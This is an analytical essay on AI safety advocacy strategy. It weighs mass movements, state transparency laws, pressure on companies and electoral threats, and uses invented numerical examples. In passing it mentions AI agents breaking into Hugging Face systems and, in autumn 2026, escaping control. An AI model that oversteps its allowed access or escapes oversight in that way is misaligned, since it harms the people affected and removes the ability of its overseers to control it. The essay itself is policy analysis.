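The 2025 fight is the only one of the four in which officials who opposed the movement's goal visibly gave in to a threat. Republican leaders had been willing to pass the ban but dropped it to save the bill. However, the threat came from a few legislators who already leaned toward the movement's position. Governors, child-safety groups and activists could encourage those legislators but could not defeat the bill. Northern Ireland's marchers were in a similar position in 1968, when the Belfast government feared a sanction that Harold Wilson, rather than the marchers, could impose.

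The episode is therefore mixed evidence in the dispute between substitution and amplification. Outside pressure seems to have worked by strengthening existing allies, which is amplification. Those allies then used the threat of a loss to move leaders who did not share their view. A movement with no allies in the governing party could not have done this, but it needed only a few because the party's majority was so small.

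The data-centre ballot measures come closer to showing that a movement can influence policy without sympathetic officials, because citizens could pass them over a council's objections. But they depended on a public that was already sympathetic, and such measures can only address questions that a town or state can put to its voters.

The effect of electoral pressure is the hardest to judge, because nearly every result fits the national swing to the Democrats. The coming votes in Congress could provide a better test. Researchers could compare Republicans who narrowly kept their seats in races with heavy AI spending to Republicans who kept theirs in equally close races without it. If the first group became noticeably more willing to support safety rules than their earlier records predict, the electoral threat probably influenced them. But campaigners may have chosen targets who were already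 under pressure over AI, and there may be too few of these Republicans to give a clear answer.

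## Should AI safety advocates press harder, change target or wait?

AI safety advocates have to plan for 2027 before anyone knows whether the 2026 elections changed how senators vote. Some want a mass movement that officials would be afraid to ignore. Others expect such a movement to damage the cause and would rather work through friendlier governments, target the companies that oppose regulation, or save their resources for a better moment.

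### The case for a mass movement

Campaigners for a pause on AI development often begin with a legislator who has heard the experts and more or less believes them, but does nothing. Acting would mean a fight with a rich industry, and hardly any voter has written to her about it. A few hundred letters from her district might help, especially if the senders seem likely to remember her answer at the next election. Another briefing won't, because she already accepts the argument. In the terms of the worked example, experts can raise v, but p·s has to come from organised voters.

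A pause suits this purpose because it is easy to explain. It also shifts the burden of proof, since companies would have to show that a more powerful model was safe before they built it. Most supporters want a global pause under a treaty, so that no country gains by carrying on alone. They also expect the demand to make audits and licences look moderate, but in the radical-flank experiments, radical demands did not clearly improve people's view of moderates.

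Asking for less did gain something in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a milder bill a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down, and several AI companies fought it. Even so, some campaigners also cite the veto as proof that asking for less gains nothing.

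Researchers at Social Change Lab came to favour a movement by studying other causes. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes most AI safety advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" (quoted in Transformer). The researchers think movements may suit a technology that changes fast and unpredictably.

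Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), an article from the same group, lists what a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. In June 2025 the AI safety movement was weak on nearly all of these. Advocates now have much more money and a friendlier Congress, but still no leader most of the public would recognise. Incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face have alarmed officials without hurting many ordinary people.

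Most of the public's grievances about AI are also not about catastrophe. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, human extinction motivated people least, scoring 14 out of 100. The group also found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

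Some advocates therefore want to recruit people through the harms they already worry about. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these symptoms of a problem that safety advocates already want to address, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power. He hopes that people who join because they oppose a data centre will also support rules on the most dangerous models.

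### The case against a mass movement

In September 2025 the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged funders to keep well away from efforts to build one. He expects other causes to capture such a movement. He thinks few people will turn out for arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those recruits will want the movement to work on those issues.

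Leicht thinks a safety movement would be unusually hard to keep on course because its demands have to keep changing. He wrote that a campaign built around a limit of 10^25 calculations for training a model would already have been unworkable in 2025. Members often treat a change of demand as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing members because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying, but a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe would not be visible.

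He also expects the movement to look manufactured. An official who hears from 5,000 campaigners cares less about their votes than about the many other voters who may agree with them. If a funder recruited and trained the 5,000, they are little evidence of what other voters think, and opponents who find out can use the funder's role to dismiss people who got involved on their own.

Opponents could cite some evidence for this charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a drive by people in AI safety that includes sponsoring social media posts, and an eight-week fellowship that required members to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. According to Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed such efforts as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money".

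Leicht's last worry is that most people, who know little about AI safety, would judge the whole field, experts included, by its most visible protesters. He accepts the research showing that radicals make moderates look better, but points out that this effect depends on the public telling the two apart, which is difficult when the same funders pay for both.

### How well do the objections hold up?

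The worry about capture has the most evidence behind it. If extinction is the least mobilising harm, a large movement will mostly consist of people who joined for other reasons. The data-centre votes are an example of how a politician could satisfy them without making any AI model safer. *Efficacy of AI activism* similarly argues that an official who only wants to calm the public doesn't need to understand the problem.

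McCoy's best reply is that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and whichever groups have organised by then will shape the law. Safety advocates who stay out of politics to avoid being captured may be left out. They also have little public attention to lose, since existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a poll cited by Transformer.

Who drafts a bill may matter more than who protests for it, because a popular bill can include clauses that few of its supporters would march for. A discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* points out that Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data-centre building would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risks from AI. Safety advocates who helped draft such a bill could benefit from its public support without having to win its supporters over to their own cause. But these clauses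 are also the easiest to drop in negotiations, because few voters would notice.

The two sides disagree about how much organisers contributed to the 2025 fight over a federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks public opposition to the ban worked because legislators believed it was genuine. He credits figures like Steve Bannon and says PauseAI contributed very little by comparison. Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode, gives organisers more credit. She told Qureshi (2026) that the ban's opponents included religious conservatives, bereaved mothers and Nashville singers, and that some of them would not have found one another without active coordination.

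If she is right, organisers can help real constituencies work together without making them look fake. Neither account is conclusive, because both come from people with a strategy to defend and because a few Republican legislators had the decisive votes.

The charge of looking manufactured is weaker now than when Leicht made it, because nobody can plausibly blame AI safety funders for 40 local votes against data centres. But those votes show only that opposition to data centres is genuine. A senator could accept this and still suspect that a few rich donors are behind the campaign for safety audits.

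### Moving to a friendlier venue

Leicht proposes smaller groups that each speak for a particular constituency, rather than a mass movement. His model is Encode, which Revanur founded in 2020, when she was 15. It began as a network of unpaid students but had trouble turning their energy into results. It then switched to bringing together people who already had a stake in AI policy, including parents, actors and AI safety researchers. Supporters of a broader movement could also cite Encode as an example, since its coalition is the kind they want, though smaller and easier to hold together.

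Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and then SB 53, the milder bill that Newsom signed in 2025. In California, an outside group that sponsors a bill usually helps draft it, finds witnesses and lobbies for it. Encode also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act alongside legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes.

The laws ask for fairly modest things:

- **California** requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.
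- **New York** requires similar safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
- **Illinois**, which acted later, added the outside audits that California had left out.

Revanur concedes that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. She values the laws mainly because they leave well-resourced states with officials who know how to regulate AI and could act quickly if Washington does not. She also argues that each law makes the next one easier, because governments are more comfortable following a precedent.

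The prescription for sympathetic governments is limited pressure, which is largely what Encode used. But its record is weak evidence that limited pressure caused the laws. Scott Wiener and Bores already wanted to regulate AI, both legislatures had Democratic majorities, and companies lost little by publishing plans they already had. Similar bills failed in Utah and Virginia, which suggests that the venue matters but doesn't show how much an advocacy group adds. Encode most plausibly influenced the laws' details, since a group that helps draft a bill can change what it requires even if some version would have passed anyway.

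In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht warned advocates not to pursue state laws. He thought these laws would do little to control the leading developers and would give opponents examples of clumsy regulation to blame on the safety movement. State laws did provoke a strong reaction, including Trump's order to challenge them in court. But they also gave Congress a model. The federal draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte aimed to apply the state laws' main duties nationwide. The evidence so far suggests that Leicht was right to expect a backlash but too pessimistic about what the laws could achieve.

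The industry's money is a risk in the states too. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support and oppose candidates in state races as well as congressional ones. A federal preemption law could also undo several years of work in the states at once.

### Putting pressure on companies

Advocates could also target the companies whose lobbying makes officials reluctant to act. Young and Schwartz (2014), in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence*, argue that this can be a movement's main strategy. They reason that politicians seldom pass a major reform if powerful corporations or agencies are united against it. Strikes, boycotts and other disruption can interfere with those institutions' operations until they relax their opposition or even ask for the reform themselves. Politicians then have less to fear from agreeing to it.

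In the worked example, this lowers c instead of raising p·s, so the movement doesn't need a bigger electoral threat than it already has.

Young and Schwartz support their argument with five cases. Their shorter account, *Why Targeting Corporations and Government Institutions Can be More Effective*, describes how strikes in the 1930s and 1940s led large manufacturers to prefer legal recognition of unions to labour unrest they could not control. Lunch-counter sit-ins and boycotts had a similar effect on businesses in the segregated South. Schwartz and Young claim that in both periods, what business leaders wanted mattered much more than which party governed. This claim directly challenges the political mediation model.

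They contrast these cases with the failure of climate legislation under Barack Obama. Large environmental groups courted a few executives politely and put no pressure on the rest. A bill to cap carbon emissions passed the House in 2009 but did not pass the Senate, despite big Democratic majorities. In Obama's first term, the White House blocked or weakened new environmental rules nearly as often as it had under George W. Bush.

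The cases make the mechanism believable, but they don't show how often it works. Young and Schwartz chose cases in which a reform succeeded, which leaves out campaigns that disrupted companies but failed to win reform. The labour case also fits their argument better for the later years than for 1935, when most large employers fought the Wagner Act, the law that guaranteed union rights. The claim that boycotts would have saved the climate bill is a guess.

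#### What boycotts do to political donations

*Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) tests one part of the mechanism more systematically. It compares 203 boycotted American firms with 203 similar firms that nobody had boycotted, measuring how donations from each firm's political action committee changed between the quarter before the boycott and the quarter after it. Subtracting the change in the comparison firms from the change in the boycotted ones removes trends that affect all firms, such as an approaching election.

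After a boycott, the targeted firms gave less to candidates, and politicians returned a larger share of those contributions. The researchers think politicians did not want the public to associate them with an unpopular company. The share returned rose by about 3.4 percent when leading newspapers ran more than one article about the boycott, but there was no detectable effect in the 70 percent of cases with only one article. Boycotts also had more effect when the public considered the issue important.

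These results are encouraging for AI safety advocates because boycotts seemed to weaken companies' political positions, even though only about 23 percent of the targets gave in. But the study measured donations, not votes or laws. The committees it covered can give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election. Most of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, which spend independently, so candidates have no donation to return.

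#### Are AI companies vulnerable?

AI companies depend on customers, employees and investors, all of whom can put pressure on them. Some customers have already tried through the QuitGPT campaign, which began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that thousands of people had pledged to cancel.

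If 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, slightly less than the Brockmans' donations. Only a much larger boycott would hurt the company financially, although bad publicity might still embarrass politicians who accept its help.

In *Raving Against the Machine*, the boycott's organisers claim some success, citing Sam Altman's admission at a staff meeting that he had mishandled OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Employees were also angry about the deal, so nobody can say how much the boycott contributed to his apology, which did not itself change the company's policy.

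The writer Rutger Bregman compares the QuitGPT campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, in a post quoted by *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*. He stresses that Montgomery's activists focused on one company in one city. But Black residents made up most of that company's passengers, while QuitGPT's supporters are a far smaller share of OpenAI's customers. Montgomery's buses also stayed segregated until a Supreme Court ruling.

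Employees are harder to replace than subscribers. Waging Nonviolence credits protests by Google's staff with making the company withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analyse drone footage. But a competitor can take the work. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026, OpenAI replaced it as the supplier of AI for the military's classified systems. Pressure on one company may therefore change its behaviour without changing the industry's.

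Most companies can accept requirements for safety plans and audits, and Anthropic has already paid for campaigns in favour of stronger safeguards. Schwartz and Young say that reform requires businesses either to accept it or to be divided over it, and they are already divided over these rules. But a pause would stop companies from building the products their investors are paying for, so they would endure a lot of disruption before accepting one.

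Companies can also retaliate. In 2025, after Encode opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. The story brought Encode more attention than it had ever had, but Revanur kept her response restrained because she expected to negotiate with OpenAI for years. A small group that wants to help write laws may prefer to leave boycotts to others.

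### Defending existing rules and preparing new ones

Defending existing laws is the alternative that takes the least effort, because a preemption bill is easier to block than to pass, especially in a Democratic Congress. Encode's coalition is well suited to this, since its members only have to agree on keeping those laws. But the laws are weak, and if the technology moves faster than they do, the public could become less safe each year even if advocates keep blocking preemption bills.

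Preparation means having a bill, expert witnesses and supporters ready before an opportunity arrives. *The current AI strategic landscape* recommends building activist, lobbying and intellectual capacity now, so that the movement can use any opportunity that comes. Movements have often gained from disasters, as opponents of nuclear power did after Three Mile Island. Leicht doubts that AI safety advocates can count on this, because AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". The first serious accident might be so large that reform comes too late.

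California is a good example of how preparation can help. Encode and its allies lost on SB 1047, but Revanur thinks the fight helped make SB 53 possible. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a panel of experts for advice, and Wiener based much of the new bill on their recommendations. The bill's supporters already had a sponsor, allies and a tested draft when Newsom became willing to sign a bill.

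Preparation was less successful in the autumn of 2026. Several federal bills were ready when news of the escaped AI agents broke, but the Senate blocked one and Trump settled for a voluntary accord. Finished bills were little use without the votes to pass them. Organisations therefore also have to recruit members in the districts of legislators who might change their minds, and they can only do that by campaigning beforehand.

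### Members, money, time and party

AI safety advocates are short of people. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300. That is too few to worry a national government, but 300 committed people would be a lot in one state legislator's district. A small movement should therefore work where a few hundred members can be noticed, and avoid tactics that reveal how small it is.

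Money is a smaller problem than it looks. Opponents can afford to outspend safety groups, though they did not in 2026. But Revanur argues that political money works best when it supports what the public already wants or when nobody is paying attention. She thinks the cryptocurrency industry won its races in 2024 because few voters cared about cryptocurrency. If so, making AI a prominent issue protects legislators who want to regulate it. This favours public campaigning over the quiet lobbying that experts are used to.

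Time may be the hardest constraint. Transformer notes that British campaigners against the slave trade organised a committee in 1787, but Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807 and took about three more decades to end slavery itself. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, a movement cannot wait through several elections. State laws, defence and pressure on companies can produce results sooner. If there are ten or fifteen years left, recruiting members now could matter more than any law passed in 2027. Nobody knows how much time there is, so it would be rash for the whole field to plan for only one of these cases.

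Revanur's answer to uncertainty is "If you do everything, you will win." This may be sound advice for a field with many organisations, but a small group that tries everything will do most of it badly.

The last constraint is that advocates need support from both parties, because the Democrats will not have 60 votes in the Senate or enough votes to override a veto. This makes Encode's conservative allies especially valuable. Support from both parties is harder to win for a pause. Leicht later argued that centrist politicians won't support one and that it will appeal only to the radical wings of both parties. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* summarises this argument fairly but disputes it. Support from Bannon and Sanders makes an issue bipartisan in one sense, but the deciding votes on a Senate bill usually come from senators whose politics fall between theirs.

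### One organisation and three governments

A hypothetical organisation with 20 staff and 5,000 members faces a receptive state legislature, a divided Congress and a reluctant president. It could ask for transparency rules, meaning safety plans and incident reports, or for a pause on developing more powerful models. The numbers below are invented and use the earlier formula, in which an official agrees if `v + p·s > c`.

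| | v and c for transparency | v and c for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| **State legislator** | 8 and 9 | 3 and 30 |
| **Wavering senator** | 4 and 10 | 1 and 40 |
| **President** | 1 and 12 | 0 and 50 |

Suppose that letters, expert testimony and a broad coalition lower c by 2 everywhere, because they show officials that the policy has support. This is enough for the state legislator to act on transparency, since 8 is more than 7. Limited pressure works in this case, which is consistent with the prescription.

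The senator still refuses, since 4 is less than 8. A threat with p = 0.2 and s = 30 adds 6, for a total of 10, so she agrees. The organisation might make this threat in a close general election or, if she is a Republican, by finding primary voters who care about AI. It should give her a specific bill to vote for and publicly support her if she votes for it.

The president's reasons for acting add up to 1 and his reasons against to 10. He cannot stand again, so the organisation cannot threaten him electorally, but its allies in Congress might be able to threaten to attach the rules to a spending or defence bill that he needs. If he expects that refusing would carry a 0.8 chance of losing something worth 15 to him, the threat adds 12 to his reasons for acting and brings them to 13, which is enough to outweigh the 10. A few Republicans used the same kind of leverage against their own leaders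 in 2025, when they put Trump's tax bill at risk.

None of this comes close to winning a pause. The senator's total is 7, and it would have to exceed 38 to move her. With p at 0.2, that would require s to exceed 185. The president's total is 12, against a threshold of 48. Even the state legislator would need a threat worth more than 25, and if one state paused development alone, companies would have a reason to move the work elsewhere.

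The next table translates this into tactics and rates the evidence for each.

| | Tactic for transparency rules | Evidence | Tactic for a pause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State legislature** | Limited pressure: help with drafting, testimony and a varied coalition | Moderate: laws passed in three states, but friendly officials may have passed them anyway | Hearings and public education, without expecting a law | Weak: no state has tried a pause on development |
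| **Congress** | Limited pressure on supporters, and electoral threats against a few waverers | Mixed: officials fear voters, but 2026 shows little apart from the national swing | Recruit members and prepare a bill | Weak: relies on a better moment arriving |
| **President** | Leverage through a bill he needs, plus defence of state laws | Thin: mainly the 2025 fight | Assertive action in principle, but the organisation has no sanction strong enough | Very weak: the closest precedent is the peace movement |

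On transparency, the organisation should put most of its effort into the state and perhaps five or ten senators. It can leave boycotts to groups that don't need to negotiate with the companies. This plan depends on the guess that c is low for modest rules. There is some reason to believe this, because companies already do much of what the rules require.

The organisation cannot use the tactic prescribed for winning a pause. The pause also lacks most of the five conditions that Amenta and colleagues think far-reaching national goals need, including a favourable partisan context. Pressing harder now would probably use up members' energy without changing a vote. The organisation would do better to build its membership and work with foreign groups on a treaty, since a country will be reluctant to pause alone.

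AI safety advocates can ask for both transparency rules and a pause, but they should not punish officials for supporting only one. If they campaign against a senator who voted for transparency because she would not support a pause, their threats to other senators will lose most of their effect.

Transparency rules could also help the case for a pause later. Leicht complained that nobody can see whether the risk from AI is rising or falling. If companies report serious incidents honestly and states publish the totals, campaigners would have a number to cite, as road-safety groups do with road deaths. A falling number would weaken the argument for a pause, and supporters of a pause should be ready to accept that.
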